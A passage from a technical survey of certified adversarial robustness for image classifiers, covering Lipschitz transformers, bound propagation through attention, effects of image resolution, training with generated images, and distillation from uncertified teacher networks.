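| LiResNet (convolutions), with generated images except on ImageNet | 82.1% / 70.0% | 55.5% / 41.5% | 46.7% / 33.6% | 45.6% / 35.0% |

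LipShiFT certifies far more images than CertViT but fewer than LiResNet, which has the same number of parameters on the three smaller datasets. Menon and colleagues describe their TinyImageNet network as nearly half the size of CertViT's, which they list at 91 million parameters. But Gupta and Verma, who created CertViT, report 9.1 million, so LipShiFT's network is about five times as large.

The CIFAR-10 version of LipShiFT without generated images has a Lipschitz constant of 192, well above the 72.9 at which CertViT certified nothing on ImageNet. The datasets differ, but the comparison shows that a Lipschitz constant is hard to interpret without the margins. EMMA trains the network to produce margins large enough for its constant, whereas CertViT mainly shrinks the constant and preserves the old outputs. Adding a margin loss to CertViT is an obvious thing to try, although Gupta and Verma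 had no success applying existing Lipschitz training methods, including GloRo, to transformers.

LipShiFT's certified radii may be too large because of how they account for dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p at test time, where p is the dropout rate. But PyTorch, the library they used, already compensates for dropout during training and leaves the values unchanged at test time, so the multiplication seems unjustified. With p = 0.6, it would make every certified radius 2.5 times too large. In their tests, this rate gave the lowest standard accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to the multiplication.

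Attacks on the networks in the table do not reveal the problem. Accuracy under attack was 65.0% on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on TinyImageNet without generated images, both above certified accuracy. Anyone reusing the code should still remove the factor and certify again.

### Passing bounds through attention

Bound-based methods don't need a global constant, because they follow one ball around one image. They can handle attention, but the bounds loosen quickly.

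Interval arithmetic finds the smallest possible softmax weight of a token by setting that token's score to its lower bound and all the others to their upper bounds. Suppose three scores lie in [0.8, 1.2], [−0.2, 0.2] and [−0.2, 0.2]. The first weight then lies in [0.48, 0.67] and the other two in [0.15, 0.29]. If all three values are exactly 5, the output must be 5, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic does not use this constraint and returns [3.9, 6.2].

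Linear bounds keep some of these dependencies. The program splits the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. It bounds each exponential from below with a tangent and from above with a chord, the same kind of upper bound that loss fusion uses, and treats the reciprocal similarly.

Products need planes instead of lines. If a lies in [a₋, a₊] and b in [b₋, b₊], then (a − a₋)(b − b₋) cannot be negative. Expanding it gives

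ab ≥ b₋a + a₋b − a₋b₋,

and the same argument with (a − a₋)(b₊ − b) gives

ab ≤ b₊a + a₋b − a₋b₊.

At the midpoint, the error of either plane is the product of the two half-widths. For a and b in [0.9, 1.1], the lower plane gives 0.99 instead of 1. Doubling the width of both intervals quadruples this error but only doubles the error for a ReLU. Loose bounds in one layer therefore loosen the bounds in the next attention layer especially severely.

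The number of products is another obstacle. A 12-layer vision transformer with 197 tokens and three heads computes 1.4 million attention scores per image. Each score is the sum of 64 products, which makes 89 million products in total, and multiplying the attention weights by the values requires another 89 million.

Published work on certifying transformers began with small text models. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues verified sentiment classifiers with up to three layers against changes to one or two words. They removed the division from layer normalization because it loosened the bounds. Xu and colleagues, who introduced loss fusion, also trained a small transformer to keep the same classification of a sentence when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Neither result applies directly to images, where an attacker can change all 196 patches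 at once.

### Whether any transformer matches the convolutional networks

Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

CertViT appears to contradict this, since it reports certificates for real attention at the same radius as LiResNet. But its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 13 points lower than LiResNet's, and even that figure is in doubt because CertViT lacks a bound for layer normalization. LipShiFT comes closer to the convolutional networks' certified accuracy, but it has no attention and is a transformer only in its overall layout.

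The recent paper *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, cited in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), seems to address the gap that Brau and colleagues describe, judging by its title. It is the first paper to read before starting a project on certified attention.

### Constraining attention, replacing it or smoothing

Replacing attention is the safest way to get a deterministic certificate from a single forward pass. LipNeXt is a better starting point than LipShiFT because its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is eight points higher at the same radius.

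Constraining attention is still an open research problem. A sensible first attempt would use distance-based attention, CenterNorm and few tokens, and train with a margin loss from the start. Logging each layer's Lipschitz bound shows early on whether the required margin is achievable. If the bound for a single attention layer is around 40, training longer is unlikely to produce a useful certificate.

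Of the three options, only randomized smoothing can keep a large pre-trained transformer intact, because it needs only the network's predictions. The diffusion-based method by Carlini and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses a vision transformer as its classifier. At the smaller radius of 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% certified accuracy for a smoothed ResNet with 2,000 forward passes per image. LiResNet certifies 35.0% with one pass. Qi and colleagues measured 433 images per second for a 96-million-parameter LipsFormer on an A100, and at that speed 2,000 passes take 4.6 seconds.

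Zargarbashi and colleagues also offer a certificate that takes less compute. It uses 50 passes to choose the class and one to decide whether to certify it. It certifies 56% of the predictions, right or wrong, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The guarantee is weaker because it limits false approvals only on average, and in this experiment the limit was 5% of future inputs. That may be acceptable for filtering a large stream of images, but not where every certificate has to hold.

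## Handling higher image resolution

Most of the ImageNet networks in the last three sections take images of 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10 images. With more pixels, an attacker can change more values, the program has to store more activations, and the network has to discard more dimensions to compute its class scores. Datasets with larger images usually have more classes too, so published comparisons tend to mix the effects of resolution and class count.

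### How radii scale with the number of pixels

An image of w × w pixels has d = 3w² values. A perturbation that changes each value by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ∞ ball of fixed radius ε contains perturbations of greater ℓ2 length as the image grows. The last column below shows how much each value changes, in brightness steps of 1/255, when an ℓ2 perturbation of length 36/255 is spread evenly over the image.

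| Image size | Values (d) | ℓ2 reach of ε = 1/255 | ℓ2 reach of ε = 2/255 | Steps per value at ℓ2 length 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 0.09 |

At a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the maximum ℓ2 norm of a perturbation grows with image resolution. The smaller radii customarily used for larger images offset part of this growth. The maximum is 0.43 for both a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and a radius of 1/255 on 64 × 64 images. Keeping 1/255 at 224 × 224 would raise it to 1.52.

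A fixed ℓ2 radius becomes smaller relative to the distance between images as resolution increases. Two images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.25 have an ℓ2 distance of 13.9 at 32 × 32 and 97 at 224 × 224. The usual radius of 36/255 is 1% of the first distance but only 0.15% of the second.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) suggests scaling the ℓ2 radius with the square root of the input dimension, which keeps the perturbation the same size relative to the image. Under this rule, 36/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 252/255 at 224 × 224, which is nearly the radius of 1 customary for randomized smoothing. LipNeXt's 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 is therefore more comparable to CIFAR-10 results at 36/255 than its 41.2% at 36/255 is.

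### What extra pixels cost

CNN-7 becomes impractical at full resolution. With 224 × 224 images, its first layer would have 3.2 million units instead of 65,536, and its first fully connected layer would have 822 million weights. A mixed loss would need about 230 GB of memory, scaling up from the earlier estimate of 19 GB for 64 × 64 images. De Palma's 3.6-day ImageNet64 run would take 22 days on the same card if throughput kept falling as it did between 32 and 64 pixels, or 44 days if it fell in proportion to the number of pixels.

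LiResNet avoids most of this growth in its first layer, the stem. Hu, Zou and colleagues gave the stem a stride of 2 for 32-pixel images, 4 for 64-pixel images and 14 for 224-pixel images. It outputs a 16 × 16 map in all three cases, so residual blocks of a given width need the same computation per image.

The extra input dimensions at higher resolution are more of a problem for interval bounds than for Lipschitz bounds, because intervals widen when a layer compresses its input. A Lipschitz layer can drop dimensions without loosening its bound, but any evidence in those dimensions no longer contributes to the margin.

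### Downsampling as a certified layer

Suppose a program averages every 4 × 4 block of pixels, separately for each colour, and passes the small image to a certified network. If the 16 values in a block change by δ₁ to δ₁₆, their average changes by

(δ₁ + … + δ₁₆)/16.

The sum is at most √16 = 4 times the ℓ2 length of the 16 changes, so the average moves by at most a quarter of that length. This holds for every block, so the averaging layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1/4. A certified radius of r on the small image therefore gives a certified radius of 4r on the large one. For example, 36/255 at 64 × 64 becomes 144/255 at 256 × 256. With 7 × 7 blocks, a 224 × 224 image shrinks to 32 × 32, and a certified radius of 1 on the large image requires a radius of 1/7, or 36.4/255, on the small one.

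There is no such gain for ℓ∞, because the average moves by ε if all 16 values move by ε in the same direction. IBP gives the same answer because, in Gowal and colleagues' rule for affine layers, the 16 weights of 1/16 add up to 1, so the half-width stays at ε.

But the ℓ∞ radius does not shrink either. Adding block averaging in front of a network certified at 1/255 on 64 × 64 images gives a 256 × 256 classifier certified at 1/255. The 13.56% that De Palma reached on ImageNet64 is a reasonable baseline for a full-resolution ℓ∞ run, provided block averaging produces images similar to those in ImageNet64.

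The gain in radius depends on the resizing method. For blocks that do not overlap, the ℓ2 constant is the ℓ2 norm of the weight vector and the ℓ∞ constant is the sum of the absolute weights. Bilinear resizing by a factor of four without antialiasing uses only four of the 16 pixels in each block, with weights of 1/4. Its ℓ2 constant is 1/2, so the radius only doubles. Keeping one pixel per block does not increase the radius. Bicubic resizing has some negative weights, which push its ℓ∞ constant above 1 and shrink the ℓ∞ radius.

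Rounding the small image to 256 brightness levels also invalidates the ℓ2 argument. A tiny change to the original image can push many averages across a rounding boundary, and changing every value of a 64 × 64 image by one level produces an ℓ2 change of 0.43.

Averaging increases the ℓ2 radius but replaces every 16 numbers with one. Two images with the same block averages always receive the same class. Black and white stripes one pixel wide become uniform grey, and the classifier can no longer use fine texture or small print.

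A learned stem can have the same advantage without discarding detail in advance. In LiResNet's 14 × 14 patches, one channel could sum the 196 red values and divide by 14. Its weight vector would have length 1, and its output would be 14 times the patch average. Other channels can keep the finer patterns. A sufficiently flexible 1-Lipschitz network at full resolution can therefore match any classifier that averages first. If its certified accuracy is lower, the cause is the training or the architecture.

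### Whether high dimension makes robustness impossible

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat images as points in the cube [0, 1]^d. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

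*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this version, which corrects a factor of two in the exponent. U is the highest probability density of the class, and U = 1 means its images are spread evenly over the cube.

The proof uses concentration of measure, which means that nearly all of a high-dimensional cube lies close to any set that fills half of it. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% at every resolution, even though typical distances between images grow with resolution.

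Real images are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If a class filled only half of the range in each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then be negative, and so uninformative, for ε below about 26, which is equivalent to changing every value by almost half the brightness range. For ℓ∞, the theorem gives the same expression, which is about −40 at ε = 1/255 even with U = 1.

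Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that the existence of a robust classifier depends on whether the data concentrate in small-volume parts of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found such concentration in three image datasets by enclosing each class in a box and measuring how fast the box's volume shrank as resolution rose. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80d) at 32 × 32 and e^(−2.91d) at 96 × 96. At these volumes, the inevitability bound is vacuous for any realistic perturbation. Filling the boxes required many altered copies of each photograph, so the exact volumes are uncertain. Small volume alone is also not enough for robustness, because the classes must be far enough apart.

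Shafahi and colleagues themselves found a case where dimension has no fundamental effect. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, which multiplies every ℓ2 distance by b. Averaging each block recovers the original image and shrinks ℓ2 distances by at least a factor of b. Any classifier for one size can therefore be converted into a classifier for the other, with its robust radius multiplied by exactly b for the larger images or divided by exactly b for the smaller ones.

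### Experiments at several resolutions

Ordinary training still produces networks that become more fragile as images grow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace this to how programs initialize weights. A unit with d inputs usually starts with weights of typical size 1/√d, so an ℓ∞ attack can move its output by about

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

They prove the same growth for deep ReLU networks at initialization, though not for residual ones. The gradient's ℓ2 norm does not grow with d, so by this argument a larger d should not make networks more fragile at a fixed ℓ2 radius.

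They tested this on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels. After ordinary training, vulnerability to small ℓ∞ attacks grew with √d, while standard accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on d but lowered accuracy somewhat. Shafahi and colleagues similarly found that, with adversarial training on enlarged MNIST images, doubling the image width doubled the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the network, as their theorem predicts.

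Real high-resolution images contain detail that enlarged low-resolution images lack. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training on the original 256 × 256 images gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness than training on downsampled copies.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 192 networks trained on the same images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each network, they measured the perturbation size at which an attack fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their mean squared errors for the most robust network at each size. Each cell gives the figure at 64 pixels, then at 400.

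| Task | Typical change per value, in steps | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| 15 types of vegetable seed | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| 30 types of food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| 10 AI image generators | 2.1 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe as a curse of dimensionality, but the total ℓ2 length of the change rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. On these tasks, higher resolution made the networks less robust at a fixed per-pixel change but more robust at a fixed ℓ2 radius.

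All of these experiments measured robustness to attacks, not certified robustness. Apparently no one has published a test of certified networks trained on the same images at several resolutions. Such a test would be fairly easy with LiResNet, since only the stem would need to change.

### Separating resolution from the number of classes

Certified results on different datasets are a poor substitute for that test. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 without generated images.

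| Dataset | Image size | Classes | LiResNet | BRONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 38.3% | 40.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 30.6% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 35.0% | 37.6% |

At a radius of 36/255, both networks certify a larger share of images on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet, even though ImageNet has five times as many classes. ImageNet also has 13 times as many training images, which probably helps, but the radius is 3.5 times smaller relative to image width. Scaled by width, 36/255 on TinyImageNet corresponds to 126/255 on ImageNet. BRONet certifies only 19.6% of ImageNet images at 108/255 and can certify no more than that at 126/255, so with a scaled radius it certifies a smaller share of images on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet.

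The effect of class count is much better established than that of resolution, because researchers have varied class count at a fixed resolution. In the LiResNet experiments on ImageNet subsets, certified accuracy fell steeply as classes were added. Hu and colleagues later trained the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt on 400 ImageNet classes and certified 30.0% of the images at radius 1, compared with 21.1% for all 1,000 classes. Loss fusion also removed an obstacle for Xu and colleagues that came from class count, not resolution.

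### Choosing the crop, stem stride and input size

For a bound-based run, 64 × 64 is a sensible starting size, with block averaging included in the certified system. Training the same architecture without certification at 64 × 64 and at a larger size can show whether more pixels could help. If standard accuracy barely rises, the larger input is probably not worth the extra computation.

A Lipschitz network can usually take the full image, because a large stride keeps the later layers small. With non-overlapping patches, a stem of stride s needs 3s² channels to keep all the information, which is 192 for a stride of 8, 588 for 14 and 768 for 16. On 224-pixel images, a stride of 8 produces a 28 × 28 map and triples the work in the blocks compared with a stride of 14 at the same width. A small network trained on block averages, with the radius divided by the block width, is a useful baseline,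 because the extra pixels are not helping if the full-resolution network cannot beat it.

A certificate for a cropped image also covers the whole image at the same radius, because the network ignores everything outside the crop. Cropping can still change accuracy by cutting off part of the object or removing distracting background. The 56 × 56 crops that Xu and colleagues used may therefore explain part of the difference between their results and De Palma's.

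ℓ2 results are comparable only if the radius refers to the same image size and the same range of pixel values. A system that enlarges its input from 32 to 64 pixels by copying must halve its certified radius. Many programs also divide pixel values by their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a radius of 0.14 in the rescaled units is only 0.028 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

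## Adding generated training images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have only 50,000 training images each, while the largest Lipschitz networks have thousands of parameters per image. Researchers therefore use image generators to produce millions of extra training images. On CIFAR-10, this has raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by up to nine percentage points.

### Signs of overfitting in larger networks

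When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0% and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 71.2% to 73.2%. But certified accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255, and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. They attribute the loss of certified accuracy in larger models to robust overfitting, in which robustness on the test images falls while robustness on the training images keeps rising, which they blame on the small dataset.

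Test accuracies alone cannot establish this. A network can also gain standard accuracy by reducing its margins, which lowers certified accuracy mainly at large radii. For example, when Lai and colleagues trained a small BRONet on CIFAR-10, the logit annealing loss raised standard accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. CIFAR-100 is as small as CIFAR-10, yet the larger LipNeXt certified more images there at all three radii. Measuring certified accuracy on the training images would help separate the two explanations, because overfitting raises it and smaller margins lower it.

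In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) checked for robust overfitting by comparing each network's best epoch with its last. Certified accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points between the two, and they concluded that robust overfitting was not a problem for the methods they tested.

The two findings are compatible. The largest LiResNet in the 2023 study has only about 11 million weights in its residual blocks, and the study tested only one ℓ2 radius, 36/255, at which LipNeXt also kept improving. Some of the study's networks overfit in the ordinary sense. Without dropout, SortNet's standard accuracy was 12.9 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

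### From generator to training run

The usual generator is a diffusion model, which makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used such images for adversarial training, and certified training can follow the same procedure with a different loss:

1. Train the generator on the original training images.
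2. Generate the new images, usually 1 to 10 million, and store them for reuse.
3. Label them. Some generators take a class as input, which then serves as the label. Otherwise, an ordinary classifier assigns one. A classifier can also discard images that do not seem to match their label.
4. Fill a fixed share of every batch with real images and the rest with generated ones.
5. Train for longer, and weaken or remove dropout, weight decay and other regularization.

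If m is the share of real images, the training loss is

m × average loss on real images + (1 − m) × average loss on generated images.

Generated images can help even when some of their labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an adversarially trained network by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues had 54.4% accuracy under attack without generated images. Adding a million generated images raised this to 60.7% when a classifier with 95.7% accuracy labeled them, and to 58.2% when the classifier's accuracy was 74.5%. Wrong labels and unrealistic images can lower a network's accuracy, but they cannot invalidate its certificates, which depend only on the finished network.

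### Gains for four Lipschitz networks

The later version of the 2023 study, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), covers four networks. Two are ℓ∞ networks, SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net, whose units compute ℓ∞ distances between their inputs and their weights. The other two are ℓ2 networks, LiResNet and a network built from LOT's orthogonal convolutions.

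Each batch had 30% real and 70% generated images, and an epoch still had 50,000 images in total. Over 600 epochs, each real image therefore appears about 180 times instead of 600. With a million generated images, each appears about 21 times.

For each method, the table shows the CIFAR-10 network with the highest certified accuracy when trained with and without generated images. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

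| Network and radius | Real images only | With generated images | Gain in certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 57.34% / 34.25% | 62.02% / 37.53% | 3.28 points |
| SortNet, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.38% / 39.72% | 54.75% / 41.78% | 2.06 points |
| LOT, ℓ2 36/255 | 77.21% / 64.53% | 81.42% / 69.05% | 4.52 points |
| LiResNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 79.33% / 65.21% | 80.28% / 68.12% | 2.91 points |

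Altstidl and colleagues report their largest gain on CIFAR-10, 5.28 points, for a SortNet without dropout. This overstates the benefit of generated images, because removing dropout had weakened the network trained on real images alone. The gain over the best SortNet trained on real images is 2.06 points. On CIFAR-100, the four networks gained between 1.1 and 8.1 points, and a SortNet without dropout again gained the most.

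Generated images also made longer training more effective. Tripling the number of epochs for the largest LOT network raised its certified accuracy from 67.58% to 69.05% with generated images, but changed it from 64.53% to 64.39% with real images alone.

The gains were larger for networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. SortNet with dropout had a gap of 4.2 points and gained 1.6 points of certified accuracy after 3,000 epochs. Without dropout, the gap was 12.9 points and the gain was 4.3 points. In the 2023 analysis, the gain rose with the gap at a similar rate for all four methods, but the starting level differed by method. The gap can therefore suggest which version of a network will benefit most, but it cannot predict the gain for a new type of network.

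Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once, because the full set of runs took about 5,000 GPU-hours. They estimate that a small change, such as another random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. The gains in the table are clearly larger than that, but most of the differences between 1, 5 and 10 million generated images are not.

### The ratio of real to generated images

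Hu, Leino and colleagues varied the ratio for a LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers. The table shows certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Real : generated images in a batch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

The best ratio is also the last one before the real images disappear altogether, so the optimum could lie beyond 1:3.

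Most of the gain does not require a particularly good generator. With a 1:1 ratio and unfiltered images from an older diffusion model, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.6%, which is 6.4 points higher than with real images alone. A newer model, EDM, added 0.5 points. Discarding the 20% of generated images whose labels had the lowest probability under a classifier added 0.4, and moving to a 1:3 ratio added 1.6. Filtering helped more on CIFAR-100, where it added 1.2 points. Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute this to generators producing mislabeled images more often when there are more classes.

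Altstidl and colleagues found a similar optimum for ℓ∞-dist Net and LOT, with certified accuracy levelling off at about 70% generated images. When the generator is poor, the mixture needs more real images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues tested this in adversarial training by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the images of each CIFAR-10 class and sampling from it. The samples were extremely blurry and the best mixture contained 80% real images, but accuracy under attack still rose by 0.9 points.

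Changing the ratio can also change the amount of training. On CIFAR, Lai and colleagues added 768 generated images to each batch of 256 real images. If an epoch means one pass through the real images, the network then processes four times as many images per epoch. The LOT results suggest that training longer on real images alone would not produce the same gain, but a fair comparison should still keep the total number of images processed equal.

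### Easier images or more varied images

Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that generated images help because they are easier to classify. A Lipschitz network uses much of its limited capacity to memorize hard images, such as outliers and images close to the boundary between two classes. Fewer generated images are hard, so the network can use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary. In support, they note that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. Ordinary networks can fit hard images more easily and learn from them, which may explain why too many generated images can lower these networks' standard accuracy.

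Altstidl and colleagues instead see generated images as regularization that closes the gap between training and test accuracy. On this view, how varied the images are matters more than how easy they are to classify.

The ratio experiment suggests that variety is at least part of the explanation. A network trained only on generated images had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 2.7 points lower than one trained on the 1:3 mixture, whereas it should have done best if ease were the whole explanation. Hu, Leino and colleagues themselves attribute this drop to overfitting.

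But overfitting does not fully explain the gains from generated images either. The smallest LiResNet in the study by Altstidl and colleagues has only about 0.9 million weights in its residual blocks and still gained up to 2.7 points. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered BRONet's accuracy, which suggests underfitting, yet generated images raised it by about three points.

Generated images also help different networks in different ways. They raised LOT's standard accuracy but hardly changed its certified radii. SortNet's certified radii grew, while its standard accuracy stayed about the same.

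Two simple experiments could test whether generated images help because they are easier or because they add variety. The first would compare a network trained on 50,000 generated images with one trained on the 50,000 real images, which removes the advantage of having millions of images. The second would remove the hardest real images without adding new ones. If generated images help because they are easier, certified accuracy should rise in both experiments.

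### LipNeXt and BRONet with generated images

Hu and colleagues added the generated images from the ratio experiment to LipNeXt's training set. The CIFAR-10 results support their diagnosis of overfitting.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million parameters, real only | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million, real only | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
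| 256 million, with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

For the 256-million-parameter network, the gain from generated images grows from 6.0 points at 36/255 to 11.6 at 108/255, so it is largest where the network had lost the most. Doubling the network to 512 million parameters improves all four figures. This is evidence against the idea that larger networks simply trade large margins for standard accuracy, since certified accuracy at 108/255 should then have fallen again. Training a 64-million-parameter network with generated images would show whether the step from 64 to 256 million also becomes harmless. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 44.1% to 51.2%.

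Adding generated training images can affect certified accuracy more than the choice of network does. On CIFAR-10, it raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%, less than a percentage point below a LipNeXt model with almost four times as many parameters. Lai and colleagues compared seven types of convolution in the same basic architecture, all with generated images, and the results ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. It is therefore hard to tell which of two architectures is better if only one was trained with generated images.

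For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues used the diffusion model EDM2 to generate two million 512 × 512 pixel images, which they mixed 1:1 with real images. Each cell below gives the result without generated images, then with them.

| Network on ImageNet | Standard | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with dense layers | 47.3% → 50.9% | 35.3% → 38.4% | 25.1% → 27.6% | 16.9% → 18.9% |
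| BRONet | 49.3% → 52.3% | 37.6% → 40.7% | 27.9% → 30.3% | 19.6% → 21.6% |

Both networks gain 3.1 points at 36/255, less than half of BRONet's gain on CIFAR-10. A smaller gain is plausible because ImageNet already has 1.28 million real images. But some of the gain may come from extra training. Each batch contained 1,024 real images in the original runs, and 512 real and 512 generated images in the new ones. If an epoch is one pass through the real images, the new runs had twice as many steps. Training on real images alone for the same number of steps would show how much this matters.

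### When generated images fail to help

Generated images have failed most clearly with bound-based losses. Altstidl and colleagues report initial results in which adding generated images severely degraded the performance of De Palma and colleagues' method, which uses mixed losses. They call the method a poor candidate for scaling.

This outcome is surprising because Mao and colleagues found that bound-based networks often overfit, and adversarial training, one part of a mixed loss, usually benefits from generated images. The ℓ∞ norm cannot be the obstacle, since both ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks improved. Settings tuned for 50,000 real images, such as α and the ℓ1 multiplier, may not suit a mixture of real and generated images. It would be worth retuning these settings and checking each network on a few hundred test images before ruling out generated images for CNN-7.

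Generated images are less certain to help a network that underfits. If certified accuracy is as low on the training images as on the test images, there is no gap for the extra images to close, and they can help only by being easier. Altstidl and colleagues got the smallest CIFAR-10 gain, 1.6 points, from a SortNet whose dropout had already kept the gap small. An underfitting network should get weaker regularization or more capacity before it gets generated images.

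### The generator's cost and its training data

Altstidl and colleagues point out that generated images add no computation for the same number of epochs, but this counts only the classifier's training, not training the generator or producing the images. A short test is enough to estimate how long the images take to produce. If a GPU generates ten images per second, two million images take 56 GPU-hours. BRONet's training on ImageNet takes about 560 GPU-hours at the speed that Hu and colleagues measured on eight H100s, so producing the images would add about 10%. Training a new generator would add more computation.

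Storage can also be a constraint. Two million colour images of 512 × 512 pixels take up 1.6 terabytes uncompressed, or 0.3 terabytes when shrunk to 224 × 224. Ten million CIFAR images need only 31 gigabytes. Public sets of generated images exist for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Lai and colleagues used these instead of making their own.

If a generator was trained on outside data, a gain may come from additional real images that reach the classifier indirectly. Both Altstidl's group and Hu, Leino and colleagues used CIFAR generators trained only on the original training images. However, Hu, Leino and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on 940 million outside images for filtering. Filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, so this outside data can explain little of the total gain.

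Outside data may have mattered more in the TinyImageNet experiment by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues. Their generator was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1,300 images per class compared with TinyImageNet's 500. Accuracy under attack rose by 5.1 points, and some of that gain may come from the additional photographs. Lai and colleagues name the generator they used for ImageNet but not its training data, so anyone repeating the experiment should check what it was trained on. A generator trained on test images would inflate both standard and certified accuracy.

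## Distilling from a teacher network that has no certificate

Knowledge distillation adds information about the existing training images instead of generating new ones. Researchers first train one network, the teacher, and then train a second, the student, to predict the labels and imitate the teacher's outputs or internal activations. For an image labeled "cat", the teacher might assign 80% probability to cat, 15% to dog and almost none to truck, which shows the student how similar the classes look, information the label alone doesn't provide.

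Distillation usually compresses a large teacher into a small student. In certified training, both networks are normally a CNN-7, and the teacher is trained adversarially, so a verifier can prove very little about it. De Palma nevertheless found that such teachers improve certified students. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images.

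| Dataset and radius | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% / 73.26% / 1.2% | 81.55% / 70.71% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% / 41.62% / 0.0% | 55.13% / 36.80% / 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% / 34.17% / 17.4% | 43.78% / 32.30% / 32.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30% / 25.34% / 0.0% | 28.17% / 17.87% / 5.6% |

### Why the teacher needs no certificate

A certificate depends only on the student's weights, and the teacher isn't used after training. The teacher therefore needs to give good answers but doesn't need a certificate, because the proof can come from the student's own bounds.

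A theorem in *MMT-ARD* (2025), a paper on distilling several teachers into one vision-language model, shows this for Lipschitz students. With a single teacher, it reduces to

student's margin anywhere in the ball ≥ teacher's margin at the image − 2Δ − 2Lε,

where Δ is the largest difference between the two networks' class scores at the unperturbed image, and L limits how fast each of the student's scores can change. If the teacher's margin is 1.0, Δ = 0.2, L = 1 and ε = 0.14, the student's margin is at least 0.32 throughout the ball. The teacher's own Lipschitz constant does not appear, so it could be enormous.

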